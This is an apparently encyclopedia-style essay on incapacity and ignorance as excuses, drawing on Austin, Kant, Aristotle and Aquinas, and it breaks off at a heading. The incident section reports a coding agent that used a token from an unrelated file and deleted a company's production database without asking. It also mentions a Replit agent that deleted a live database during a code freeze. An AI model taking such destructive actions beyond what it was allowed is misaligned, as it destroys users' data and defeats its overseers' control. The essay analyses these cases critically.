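# Incapacity and ignorance as excuses, and whether they weaken as AI systems grow more capable

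## What is an excuse based on incapacity, and how is it applied to capable AI?

An excuse is a reason why someone who did wrong is not to blame, or is less to blame. Many excuses appeal to a limit on the person who failed. For example, a swimmer could not reach a drowning child in time, or a nurse did not know that a colleague had mislabelled a vial. Moral philosophers and courts accept such excuses within bounds, and they tend to expect more of people who can do more. The same excuses now come up over artificial intelligence (AI) agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks on a computer by issuing their own commands. When an agent does damage, its users and makers argue about whether it could have done better and whether anyone could have known what it would do. Because these agents are often very good at the work, the claim that one of them "couldn't help it"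 can be hard to believe. This suspicion leads to the argument that the more a system can do, the less readily anyone should excuse its failures.

### Excuse, justification and exemption

Discussions of excuses usually start with J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1957), which distinguishes two replies to an accusation. A person who offers a justification accepts responsibility for the act but denies that it was bad, while a person who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility for it. Suppose you dropped the tea-tray. "A row was about to break out" is a justification if you meant the crash to stop the row, whereas "There was a wasp" is an excuse.

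Excuses rarely clear a person completely. Someone who pleads clumsiness swaps a worse charge for a milder one and gets, in Austin's phrase, "only out of the fire into the frying pan". Whether an excuse is acceptable also depends largely on the stakes, so "I didn't notice" can excuse treading on a snail but not on a baby.

Paulina Sliwa, in *The Power of Excuses*, distinguishes another reply, that the person did not act at all. If someone drugs you, wraps your fingers round a gun and pulls the trigger, you have killed nobody and have nothing to excuse. Sliwa mainly disagrees with R. Jay Wallace, who holds that an excuse shows that the agent broke no moral obligation. Sliwa objects that this makes excuses hard to tell from justifications. A witness who gives false testimony under police intimidation may act wrongly and still have an excuse. On Sliwa's account, an excuse changes how other people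 may respond to a wrong, but the act remains wrong. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and *Excuse, justification and collapse* (2024) is pessimistic about stopping moral excuses from turning into justifications. The dispute matters for incapacity because "It could not have done better" might mean that an agent did wrong blamelessly or, if "ought implies can" (nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do), that the agent did no wrong.

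An exemption is a reason why someone is not a fit subject of blame at all. The contrast with excuses goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* credits the terms to Gary Watson. A driver who hits a cyclist because her brakes failed without warning has an excuse for that collision, but everyone still expects her to drive carefully. A two-year-old who releases a handbrake is exempt, because nobody can reasonably demand better of a child that age. Whether an AI system is exempt is a separate question from whether it has an excuse for a particular failure.

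### "I could not" and "I did not know"

Philosophers usually hold that an agent is morally responsible for an action only if it had enough control over what it did and was aware enough of what it was doing. Each condition has a matching excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the plea of ignorance with John, who presses a wall button that he mistakes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John had full control of his finger but did not know what pressing the button would do. If he had instead seen the treadmill start by itself and been unable to reach the stop switch in time, his excuse would be lack of control.

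Both pleas are capacity-based when they appeal to what the agent could not do or could not have known. Ignorance that the agent could have avoided does not qualify. If John did not know that the button started the treadmill, but a sign above it said so, he could have known, and most people would say that his ignorance was partly his own doing.

### Fault, mistake and liability

A fault is a deliberate or careless failure to meet a standard that bound the agent. A mistake, as opposed to a fault, is a failure that happens even though the agent met the standard. A surgeon who follows sound practice and still loses the patient has made at most a mistake in this sense. Everyday speech uses "mistake" more loosely. In one of Austin's examples, a man sets out to shoot his own donkey, takes careful aim and finds that he has killed his neighbour's. He shot it "by mistake", but he may well have been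 at fault, since he could have looked more closely at the donkey.

A person is negligent when they take less care than a reasonable person would in the circumstances, even if they did not notice the risk. Someone who notices an unjustified risk and takes it anyway is reckless. Civil courts use negligence to decide who must pay for harm. Criminal courts use it more sparingly, as in *Regina v. Finney* (1874), which Austin reprints. Finney, an attendant at an asylum, had told a patient to get out of the bath. A new colleague distracted him with a question, and he turned on the hot tap instead of the cold and scalded the patient to death. The judge told the jury that manslaughter required gross negligence, and they acquitted Finney.

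Strict liability does not require fault. In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, H. L. A. Hart describes crimes for which the accused has no defence even if he took proper care and did not know the facts that made his act illegal. His example is a statute against selling adulterated milk, under which even a careful dairyman is liable if he sells it, and no one has to claim that he was careless. Strict liability therefore differs from a rule that presumes fault, under which the dairyman's care would still matter if he could prove it.

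AI researchers sort failures in another way, by cause. A competence failure occurs because a system lacks the ability to do what its users wanted, and an alignment failure occurs because the system pursues something else. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, explains the difference with a military drone that shoots a child. Perhaps the drone cannot aim, or cannot make sense of its camera images. Or perhaps every soldier in its training data wore a hat and every civilian went bareheaded, so that it learned to shoot people in hats, and the child had one on. In that case the drone's aim is excellent. (Talk of what a system "pursues" or is "trying" to do is shorthand here for the behaviour that training has produced, and implies nothing about an inner life.)

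The essay counts many blunders by coding agents, such as deleting files, as alignment failures because the agents are perfectly able to leave files alone. But it also allows that an agent sincerely trying to help may not understand that the user wants the files kept, which looks more like a gap in competence. One commenter complained that the essay's definition is so loose that any buggy program would be misaligned. As a rough test, a failure is one of competence if more ability, with the same aims, would have prevented it.

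Whether a failure is one of competence does not determine whether anyone is at fault for it, or vice versa. For example, a company that sells a drone that cannot aim may be gravely at fault, even though the drone's failure is purely one of competence.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent that could not have done better, or could not have known what it was doing, is not to blame for its failure.
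2. The more capable a system is, the fewer of its failures are ones that it could not have avoided.
3. So a failure by a highly capable system is more probably a fault, and less probably a mistake, than the same failure by a weaker one.
4. So whoever has to judge such a failure should presume fault.

Step 1 is a moral claim about blame, while Step 2 is a factual claim that evidence about what AI systems can do can directly support or weaken.

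Step 3 is also about evidence. It uses a system's capability to infer the likely cause of a failure. For example, a weak system might fail 100 times in a month, 80 times because the task was beyond it and 20 times through fault. Its stronger successor might fail 40 times, 20 for each reason. Both systems commit the same number of faults, but the chance that any given failure is a fault rises from 20 percent to 50 percent. The stronger system may still be much safer, since the claim is only about the mix of failures.

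Step 4 is a legal claim, or at least a claim about the kind of rule courts use. People use such a rule to decide a case when they do not know what happened, and it can have one of three strengths.

The weakest form of presumption is a permissive inference, which allows a judge or jury to infer fault from the failure itself but does not require them to. The accuser still has to persuade them. A stronger rule shifts the burden of proof, so the defendant loses unless he shows that he met the standard. This is what "presumption of fault" most naturally means, and it reverses the ordinary position in criminal trials. *Theories of Criminal Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that the accused can normally stay silent safely until the prosecution has proved the offence. The strongest form is a conclusive presumption, which no evidence can rebut. A conclusive presumption of fault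 would in practice be strict liability. Hart describes something close to a conclusive presumption in some legal systems, which, because actual knowledge is hard to prove, impute to the accused what a reasonable man would have known, even if he did not know it.

The steps also don't specify whether the accused is the system or its developer, the company that trained and released it. If it is the system, the excuses concern what it could do and know in the session where it failed. If it is the developer, they concern what the company could have foreseen, tested for and prevented, and step 2 would have to be about the company's growing capacities. The practical meaning of a presumption also depends on who is accused. Courts can order a company, but not a language model, to pay damages, so a presumption against the model would mostly guide decisions such as whether to retrain it or take away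 its access.

### An agent deletes a company's data

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs bookings for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing, an AI agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers depended on. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

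The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using an access token it found in a file unrelated to the job. Crane's team had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. One command, with no confirmation step, deleted the production volume in nine seconds, by Crane's account. The backups appeared to be gone too, and PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered everything, according to its own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab added that Railway's dashboard already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, and that Railway had now extended the delay to direct commands.

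The rule that the agent quoted afterwards forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so the rule's wording did not cover deleting a storage volume. The deletion still clearly went against the rule's purpose, and nobody had asked for it. In an earlier and clearer case, in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

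Crane anticipated the reply that PocketOS should have used a better model, and answered that it was already using the best one on the market. Much like the argument above, this answer appeals to capability to rule out an excuse. But at least three different kinds of explanation for the deletion are possible.

One excuse is that the agent *could not* have done better. Abdelwahab leans this way when he writes that agents have "no real sense of blast radius", meaning how far the damage from a command will spread. If the model lacks that sense, the deletion was a competence failure and the excuse is inability. His further remark that a "next word predictor" will behave like one is a plea of exemption rather than an excuse, because it would cover anything the agent ever did. One could test the claim of inability by rerunning the session many times to see whether the model ever stops to check.

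Another excuse is that the agent *did not know*. When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked the volume's identifier or Railway's documentation. Its abilities were intact, but it had a false belief about one volume, as John had about one button, so the question becomes whether it should have checked. The agent's statement is weak evidence, though, because a language model composes such an explanation after the event, and the explanation may not describe what actually produced the command. Agents also readily use the language of blame. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that another agent attributed the loss of the professor's syllabus and lecture notes to "my own carelessness".

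Another possibility is that the agent *was not trying to* stay within its limits. On this account, it could have asked and had enough reason to, but its training had shaped it to clear obstacles and finish the job, and it treated the rules as one more consideration. That would be an alignment failure. The wording needs care, because "it wasn't trying to" is an accusation when it refers to following the rules, but an excuse, and probably a true one, when it means that the agent never meant to destroy live data.

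More than one account may be correct, because the agent did more than one thing. Austin remarked that Finney turned on the hot tap by mistake, and the patient was scalded as a result, but that Finney did not scald the patient by mistake. Whether an excuse works depends on which part of the events it is meant to cover. The agent's false belief about the volume might excuse the loss of the live data, but it does not excuse taking a token from an unrelated file or deleting anything without asking.

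The companies' responsibility is a separate question. If the agent could not judge what its commands would affect, the question is why Anthropic and Cursor offered it for work near live systems. If it did not know what the token could do, attention shifts to Railway, and to PocketOS for leaving the token where the agent could find it. If training had taught it to put finishing the job above the rules, that points back to Anthropic. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the model's own part for a separate post.

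## Does "ought implies can" put more capable agents at fault when they fail?

The principle that "ought implies can" means that a doctor has no duty to cure an incurable disease, and that a passer-by with two broken arms has no duty to pull a stranger out of a river. The plea "I couldn't have done better" gets much of its force from this principle. But the principle doesn't imply that people who can do something have a duty to do it, so it doesn't show that a more capable agent is at fault for more of its failures. That conclusion needs a separate premise, that power creates duty, which is far more contentious than the principle itself.

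### The principle and its history

Philosophers usually credit "ought implies can" to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1793 that "duty commands nothing but what we can do", but the idea is older. Buckwalter and Turri, in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, trace support for it back to Cicero, and Roman lawyers had a maxim that nobody can owe the impossible.

Kant mostly used the principle to infer ability from duty, whereas people who offer excuses use it to infer from their inability that they had no duty. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he imagines a man whose prince orders him, on pain of death, to give false evidence against an honourable person. Kant argues that the man may not dare to predict that he would refuse, but has to admit that he could, because he knows that he ought to. The two inferences are logically equivalent, but a strict Kantian can answer "I couldn't"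 with "you ought to have, so you could". Scholars still dispute what Kant meant. Robert Stern, in *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'? And Did Kant Think It Does?* (2004), doubts that he wanted to adjust the moral law to fit human weakness. If Stern is right, Kant is a poor authority for a generous view of excuses.

A careful statement of the principle has to mention time. Elzein uses the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji's version in *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation*. Roughly, as of time t, a person ought to do something at time t* only if, as of t, they can do it at t*. For example, at noon you have a duty to be at the station at six only if at noon you can still get there by six.

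For Elzein, the appeal of "ought implies can" probably lies in the thought that it is unreasonable to demand the impossible. Waters (2018), in *Fairness, "Ought Implies Can", and the Origin of Alternate Possibilities*, follows the philosopher David Copp in appealing to fairness, and thinks the same concern explains why we shouldn't blame people for what they could not avoid. Bart Streumer argues that nobody today has a reason to travel back in time and prevent the slave trade, however much good it would do, and that the obvious explanation is that nobody can.

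### From "can" to "ought"

"Ought implies can" means that if someone has a duty to do something, they can do it. It follows that someone who can't do something has no duty to do it, and people rely on this when they offer incapacity as an excuse. The principle does not imply the converse, that someone who can do something has a duty to do it, just as "all surgeons are doctors" does not show that all doctors are surgeons.

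Suppose Ruth cannot play the piano. If the pianist doesn't turn up at her cousin's wedding, nobody can complain that Ruth doesn't play. She then takes lessons for five years. At the next wedding the pianist doesn't turn up either, and Ruth still doesn't play. She can no longer defend herself by saying that she can't. But she has done nothing wrong unless she had a duty to play, perhaps because she had promised to stand in, and piano lessons don't create such a duty. Even if she had promised, and then played some wrong notes, whether she was at fault would depend on what she could fairly be expected to deliver and on whether she had practised.

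Ordinary people also distinguish ability from duty, at least when the question is about law. In one experiment, Buckwalter and Turri told American volunteers about Michael, the only person near a pond where a small girl is drowning. In one version, Michael can swim fast enough to save her. Among readers asked about his legal position, 61 percent said he was able to save her but had no legal obligation to. Among those asked about his moral position, 83 percent said he was able to save her and had an obligation to. Michael's ability was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what people think law and morality require.

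The volunteers also rated whether Michael deserved blame for the girl's death, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. When he was able to save her, the average was 4.6 among those asked about law and 4.1 among those asked about morality. The story didn't say whether he had tried to save her, which may be why people hesitated to blame him even when they knew he could swim.

### Does power create duty?

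The missing premise would have to be that ability can create duty. Its best-known version comes from Peter Singer, who argues in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. If you see a child drowning in a shallow pond, you ought to wade in, even though you will ruin your clothes. On this view, a strong swimmer who can rescue someone from a rough sea at little risk may have a duty that a weak swimmer, who would probably drown, lacks. Each new ability that lets an agent prevent harm with less sacrifice can bring new duties with it.

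Hans Jonas reached a similar conclusion by another route in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. He thought modern technology had given people a power over nature and future generations that earlier moral philosophers had never had to consider, and that people's responsibility had grown to match. His model was a parent with a newborn child. The child depends on the parent to survive, and for Jonas that dependence is enough to create a duty. He reversed Kant's slogan, arguing that we ought because we can, since our power is already affecting the world.

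The bare rule "whoever can, ought" is false. A locksmith can open his neighbour's front door but has no duty to, and a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a sixth has a duty not to. Singer's version avoids such cases with its condition about sacrifice, but it has other problems. Buckwalter and Turri note that some people think the duty to help extends until we would be worse off than the people we are helping, and that many find this implausible. It is also unclear what Singer's premise requires when many people could help. If one of forty strong swimmers on a beach reaches a drowning person first, it seems odd to say that the other thirty-nine failed in a duty.

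A more modest view treats ability as a requirement for having a duty. Buckwalter, in *Ability, Responsibility, and Global Justice*, quotes Onora O'Neill's claim that individuals and institutions "can have obligations if but only if they have adequate capabilities" to fulfil them. On this view, a capable agent may still have no duty in a particular case. Something else has to assign the duty, such as a promise, a job or the agent's having created the danger.

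I think the most defensible way to connect power with duty is to say that greater ability can raise the standard for someone who already has a duty. A lifeguard has a duty to rescue swimmers because she took the job, and her strength affects how much that duty can reasonably demand of her. But even Singer's stronger premise wouldn't show that a capable rescuer who tries and fails is at fault. It requires her to prevent the harm if she can, so we still have to ask whether she could have succeeded on that occasion.

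### Austin's golfer

The classic case is in "Ifs and Cans", a 1956 lecture reprinted in Austin's *Philosophical Papers* (1961). A golfer misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in exactly those conditions, not that he would have holed it in better ones. He also doesn't mean that he would have holed it if he had tried, because he did try. Austin concludes that a human ability is "inherently liable not to produce success, on occasion, and that for no reason".

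The example is a problem for a popular definition of ability, on which you can do something if and only if you would do it if you tried. One response is to distinguish general ability from specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates the distinction with a trained tennis player. When she is at the service line with a racket and a ball, she has the specific ability to serve, meaning she can do it there and then. When she is miles from a court with no racket, she has only the general ability, which comes from her training. A defender of the definition can say that the golfer had the general ability to hole short putts but lacked the specific ability to hole that one.

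This response makes it hard to use ability to judge excuses. Suppose "he could have holed it" is true only if he would have holed it under exactly the same conditions, including the state of his nerves. If earlier events determine later ones, then nobody who fails could have succeeded. Elzein points out that, combined with "ought implies can", this means nobody ever leaves a duty unfulfilled. Every failure would have the same excuse, whether the agent was an expert or a beginner. We need a looser sense of "can" to separate excusable failures from the rest.

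Philosophers have tried to spell out such a sense in terms of reliability. On Romy Jaster's view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a person has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. A lucky success is then not enough. A novice who hits a hole-in-one on her first attempt was physically able to do it, but, in Elzein's example, it was still out of her control if she could never repeat it. A miss doesn't disprove an ability either. (Testers of AI models also measure ability by success rates over many attempts, so a single failure raises the same question there.)

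A claim that an agent can do something should also state the situations in which it can. In *On General and Non-General Abilities*, Kittle (2022) imagines a nervous learner, Dan, who can drive on wide, straight roads in good weather with no traffic, and perhaps nowhere else. It would be misleading to say simply that Dan can drive, and unfair to use that claim to blame him for skidding on an icy lane. An expert's abilities are also limited to certain situations, though to a wider range of them.

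An expert's isolated miss shows very little about general ability. If a golfer has holed 950 of her last 1,000 short putts, one more miss lowers her success rate from 95 percent to about 94.9 percent, so we should still believe that she can hole short putts.

It shows even less about fault, because the same miss can have several explanations. A gust of wind may have moved the ball, in which case she lacked the specific ability to hole the putt, and her skill doesn't weaken that excuse. She may have been careless, chatting instead of lining up the putt. Or she may have taken proper care and still missed, as she does with one short putt in 20. In that last case, it may be true both that she could have holed the putt and that there is nothing she should have done differently.

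Whether an expert golfer is at fault for missing a putt depends on what she had a duty to do. If she had guaranteed to hole it, missing would breach the guarantee. But a guarantee to hole every putt in a long run would require something she cannot do. If she has a 95 percent chance on each putt, and the putts are independent, her chance of holing 100 in a row is about 0.6 percent. She can hole each of them, in the sense that she is reliable at putts of that kind, but she can't reliably hole all of them. "Ought implies can" therefore counts against a duty never to miss. Elzein suggests that when it is uncertain whether someone can succeed, they may have a duty to try even if they could not have a duty to succeed. For the golfer, that would mean lining up the putt and concentrating, which she can do every time. If she fails to do these things, inability doesn't excuse her, however good her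 record is otherwise.

### Objections to the principle

Some philosophers reject "ought implies can". An influential objection is that it would let people escape their duties by making themselves unable to fulfil them. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (1984) gives the example of Adams, who promises at noon to meet Brown at six. At five Adams goes to a cinema 65 minutes away from the meeting place, simply because he wants to see the film. From then on he can't arrive on time. If inability removes duty, Adams no longer has a duty to meet Brown at six, and going to the cinema seems too easy a way to escape it.

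Peter Vranas defends the principle in *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (2007). He argues that an obligation to do something involves a reason to do it, and that people have reasons to do only what they have both the ability and the opportunity to do. A defender of the principle can say that Adams no longer has a duty to arrive at six once it is too late, but is to blame for making himself unable to. At noon he could still keep the promise, so he had a duty to keep it, and he broke that duty by going to the cinema. He may also have acquired new duties, such as phoning Brown. I find this reply mostly convincing, but it implies that at half past five Brown would be wrong to say that Adams ought to be there at six, which is a natural thing to say.

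Sinnott-Armstrong instead thinks the principle seems true because "ought" implies "can", but only conversationally. If I tell you that you ought to take the next train, you will assume I think you can, because otherwise my advice would be pointless. But when Brown complains about Adams, he isn't advising him, so he can say without contradiction that Adams ought to be there but can't be.

Turri, in *How "Ought" Exceeds but Implies "Can"*, tested a version of this idea on 120 Americans. They read about Alex, who has promised to deliver a package by 4pm, and whose sister Julia tells him that he ought to. In one version she adds that it is no longer possible, in another that it is barely possible, and in a third she adds nothing. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Julia was describing a moral obligation, and that she was encouraging Alex to deliver the package. The obligation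 ratings hardly changed, at 5.1 when delivery was impossible, 4.9 when it was possible and 4.8 when she added nothing. The encouragement ratings were 4.3 when delivery was impossible, compared with 5.8 and 6.4 in the other two versions. We would expect this pattern on Sinnott-Armstrong's view, although participants agreed only fairly mildly in all three versions that Julia was describing an obligation.

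Streumer's example is harder for the conversational view to explain, because "You ought to go back and prevent the slave trade" seems false, not just unhelpful. A critic can reply that inability removes some duties but not all. That reply saves the objection, but the critic must then explain which duties survive and why.

Peter Graham's *'Ought' and Ability* (2011) attacks the principle with cases in which someone cannot help doing something terrible. Suppose a surgeon with an irresistible compulsion is about to kill one patient for organs that will save five others. It seems permissible for a bystander to stop him by force, even though the five will then die. Graham thinks the best explanation is that the surgeon is acting wrongly. But the surgeon can't refrain, so it must be possible to act wrongly without being able to do otherwise. A defender can answer that the patient's right not to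 be killed is enough to explain why the bystander may step in. We may also stop a sleepwalker from pushing someone off a balcony without first deciding whether the sleepwalker is breaking a duty. This seems to me a good answer, but it relies heavily on rights that exist even when nobody is able to respect them.

### What ordinary people think

Defenders of "ought implies can" have often claimed that it is common sense. Buckwalter and Turri tested this in 2015 with eight experiments on Americans recruited online. Participants in each experiment read a short story and picked one of four descriptions, which covered every combination of having or lacking a duty and being able or unable to fulfil it. The wording varied between "obligated", "ought" and "duty".

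| Story | Participants | Share who chose "has the duty but is unable" |
|---|---|---|
| Walter promised to collect Brown from the airport but has a car crash, or has depression | 80 | 80% (crash), 88% (depression) |
| A playground safety worker sees broken glass but has sudden paralysis, or a panic attack | 160 | 88–98% (paralysis), 89–95% (panic attack) |
| The airport story again, about "you" or about Walter | 164 | 89% (you), 76% (Walter) |
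| A lifeguard can reach only one of two drowning swimmers | 41 | 93% |
| A bystander at a pond has been paralysed suddenly, or since birth | 81 | 88% (suddenly), 95% (since birth) |
| The bystander cannot swim fast enough, or no human could | 81 | 90% (he cannot), 95% (no human could) |
| The bystander is suddenly paralysed, or can swim; question about moral or legal obligation | 160 | 78% (paralysed, moral obligation) |
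| Walter's car crash again; question about obligation or blame | 79 | 85% (obligation) |

In the story about lifelong paralysis, 95 percent of participants said that the man ought to save the girl, although his legs had never worked and he was never able to wade in. When Buckwalter and Turri repeated this experiment with 80 new participants and the word "duty", the figure was 85 percent. The airport story is weaker evidence against "ought implies can", because people might mean only that Walter had an obligation before the crash, which a believer in the principle would accept.

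Buckwalter describes one of the experiments by Vladimir Chituc and colleagues (2016), in which Brown promises to meet Adams at the cinema for a six o'clock film. In one version his car breaks down on the way. In the other he decides he doesn't want to go and dawdles until it is too late. Both groups of participants strongly disagreed that he could still get there by six. But they tended to agree that he ought to get there when he had dawdled, and tended to disagree when the car had broken down. Their judgements about "ought" correlated with their judgements about blame, but not with their judgements about "can".

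The two sets of results are less consistent than they first seem. Most of Buckwalter and Turri's participants said that Walter kept his obligation after a car crash, whereas most people in the other study seem to have thought that a breakdown released Brown from the obligation, as "ought implies can" would predict. The missing correlation with "can" is also weak evidence, because Brown was unable to get there in both versions and nearly everyone agreed about this, which left little variation for anything to correlate with. The dawdling case is still a counterexample to the claim that ordinary people accept the principle without exceptions.

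The wording of the questions also matters. Miklos Kurthy, Holly Lawford-Smith and Paulo Sousa (2017) repeated the car crash story and found the same majority for "obligated but unable". But when they worded the question differently, according to Buckwalter, a large majority said that the person was not obligated *because* he was unable. They concluded that people do think obligation depends on ability. Buckwalter reads the result more cautiously, as a sign that people often infer a lack of duty from inability without treating the link as a strict rule. This seems about right to me. People may also take "he has an obligation" to mean that he made a promise, which nobody denies. Even a clear majority would only tell us what people think about duty, and they could be wrong.

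### If the principle is about blame

The link between ability and blame has stronger support. In their last experiment, Buckwalter and Turri gave some participants the car-crash story with a question about blame, and 97 percent of them said Walter was unable to collect Brown and not blameworthy. They suggest that people may accept "blame implies can" and that philosophers may have mistaken it for "ought implies can", but they call the experiment only an initial test.

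On this view Walter failed to do something he ought to have done, and the crash excuses him. This fits Sliwa's account, on which an excused act remains wrong. In a further study by Turri, which Buckwalter reports, participants read about a manager whose brain chemistry made it impossible for her to give a deserving employee a good evaluation. Most said she had a legitimate excuse for not fulfilling an obligation, and few said there was nothing to excuse. If Walter still had an obligation, it makes sense for him to apologise to Brown and perhaps to pay for the taxi, even though Brown has no grounds to blame him.

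Replacing "ought implies can" with "blame implies can" doesn't help the case against capable agents. If blame implies can, agents who could not have succeeded are not to blame, but it doesn't follow that agents who could have succeeded are. Austin's golfer could have holed the putt, but whether anyone should blame him for missing still depends on how he went about it.

People may nevertheless be quicker to blame an agent whose inability they can't see. When Walter had crashed his car, all the participants in the first experiment agreed that he was literally unable to collect Brown, and their average rating for blame was 1.95 out of 7. When he had depression, only 32 percent agreed, and the average was 4.49. Buckwalter and Turri suspect that stigma about mental illness explains the difference. I would guess that experts face a milder version of the same disbelief when they say that they couldn't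 do something they usually do well. Such disbelief is sometimes reasonable, but it concerns whether the excuse is true, and a true excuse is no worse for being surprising. (Negligence law is less forgiving, and generally refuses to excuse people for being clumsy.)

"Blame implies can" also needs an exception for people who make themselves unable to do what they should. Adams couldn't reach Brown by six, but he is still to blame because he could have skipped the film. The principle should therefore be that people are to blame only if they could have avoided the failure at some point, including by not getting into the situation.

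With this change, greater ability does weaken some excuses. Suppose a storm traps an expert climber and a novice on a ridge, and neither can get down in time to keep a promise. Both saw the clouds that morning, but only the expert knew what they meant, so she could have turned back and has a weaker excuse than the novice.

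## When does ignorance excuse, and does knowing more take the excuse away?

Philosophers who write about ignorance as an excuse usually focus less on how much a person knew than on why they lacked the one piece of knowledge that mattered. The example of the expert climber therefore may not show that, in general, the more people know, the less often they can plead ignorance. On one modern view, ignorance excuses so often that experts and novices alike are rarely to blame.

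### Aristotle's tests

Much of the debate starts from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* (fourth century BC). Aristotle holds that people deserve praise or blame only for what they do voluntarily, and that they act voluntarily when the action starts in them and they are aware of its particular circumstances. Ignorance can therefore make an action involuntary, but he sets three conditions on this excuse.

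For Aristotle, ignorance excuses only if it concerns particulars, such as who the victim is, what the instrument is or what the action will bring about. Merope, for example, took her son for an enemy. Another man set off a catapult when he only wanted to show how it worked, and someone might give a sick man a drink to save him and kill him with it. Ignorance of what one ought to do does not excuse. Aristotle thinks every wicked man is ignorant in this way, and people blame him for it. Philosophers now call the two kinds factual and moral ignorance. John, who took the treadmill button for a light switch, was factually ignorant. If he had known what the button did and seen nothing wrong with knocking Mary over, his ignorance would have been moral.

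The person must also act *because of* ignorance, not merely *in* ignorance. A drunk or enraged man may not know what he is doing, but the drink or rage explains his action better than his ignorance does. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas turned this distinction into a test in *The Summa Theologica* (English translation 1947). Ignorance causes an act only if knowledge would have prevented it. If a man unknowingly kills his father, but would have done so even if he had recognised him, his ignorance did not cause the killing and does not excuse it.

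Finally, the person must regret what happened. If a man learns what he has done and isn't troubled by it, Aristotle calls his act neither voluntary nor involuntary, but puts it in a separate class, the "not voluntary". This condition looks odd, since a later feeling can't change what someone did. One explanation is that regret is evidence about Aquinas's question, because a man who is glad of the result would probably have done the same thing had he known. Grgić (2021), in *Ignorance, Involuntariness, and Regret in Aristotle*, instead reads acts that come about because of ignorance as a kind of luck, which pains people because they find that they did something to which they contributed nothing as agents. Either way, regret alone can't count for much, since people also regret getting caught.

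Later in Book III, Aristotle adds that lawmakers punish some people for the ignorance itself. They double the penalties for drunken offenders, because a man has the power not to get drunk. They also punish people who are ignorant of laws that they ought to know and that are not difficult, and people who are ignorant through carelessness, "since they have the power of taking care". Blame for ignorance here depends on the capacity to avoid it. The coding agent's wrong guess about PocketOS's storage volume may be ignorance of this kind, because the agent could have looked the volume up.

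In Book V, Aristotle calls a harm a misfortune if no one could reasonably have expected it, and a mistake if people could have expected it but it does not come from vice. A person who harms someone knowingly but without deliberation, for example in anger, commits an injustice without being an unjust person, while one who harms by choice is vicious. Many of Aristotle's "mistakes" would now count as negligence. The man demonstrating the catapult suffered a misfortune if it went off because of a hidden crack. But if he had loaded it and pointed it at the crowd, he made a mistake in Aristotle's sense, and a modern court would probably find him at fault.

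The same chapter allows pardon for errors people make because of ignorance, and refuses it for errors they make in ignorance but because of a passion that is neither natural nor human. Phillips-Garrett (2017), in *Sungnōmē in Aristotle*, argues that a person with such a passion gets no pardon because he is already exempt from blame. His desires are so savage that he seems to lack reason, as a beast does. On this reading, *sungnōmē*, the Greek word translated as "pardon", means a correct judgement that blame would be unfair, so it does not apply where blame was never possible. It also has little to do with forgiveness, which people extend to those who are to blame.

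Scholars still disagree about how strict Aristotle meant to be. Grgić (2026), in *Aristotle on when Ignorance is an Excuse*, argues that Aristotle's conditions can be relaxed somewhat, though he grants that at first glance they seem to excuse only victims of bad luck. He thinks ignorance can legitimately excuse many actions that are not fully involuntary. *Moral Ignorance and Blameworthiness in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, a master's thesis by O'Hagan (2016), questions most commentators' view that Aristotle allows no excuse for moral ignorance. O'Hagan imagines a man who grows up without guidance in a corrupt society, then enters a better one and behaves badly there. It would be harsh to blame him as much as someone who had a good upbringing and let himself go. And if lawmakers punish ignorance only of laws that are "not difficult", ignorance of difficult ones may excuse.

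### Ignorance that study can overcome

Aquinas explicitly links the excuse of ignorance to capacity. He calls ignorance invincible when study cannot overcome it, and says it is then never a sin, because the person cannot get rid of it. Vincible ignorance is a sin only if the person had a duty to know. Everyone has a duty to know the articles of faith, the universal principles of right, and what their own position in life requires. Nobody has a general duty to know the theorems of geometry, even if they could easily learn them.

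Being able to learn something is different from having a duty to know it. A brilliant person could learn far more than a dull one, but on Aquinas's account that does not by itself make the brilliant person's ignorance worse. A surgeon must know anatomy because she operates on people, while a gifted mathematician who has never studied it is not at fault unless he tries to operate too.

Aquinas also grades cases of vincible ignorance by how guilty the person is. Some people keep themselves ignorant on purpose so that they can sin more freely. He calls this affected ignorance, and thinks it makes the act more voluntary and so worse. Critics sometimes allege the same of companies that avoid learning about risks. Other people are too busy or too lazy to learn what they should, or drink until they can't think. Their ignorance makes what they do next less serious, but does not clear them. Even a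 drunken killer, who commits the two sins of drunkenness and murder, is less guilty of the murder than a sober one. Aquinas suggests that the double penalty in Aristotle may have been meant as a deterrent, since drunk people do more harm than sober ones.

### Benighting acts

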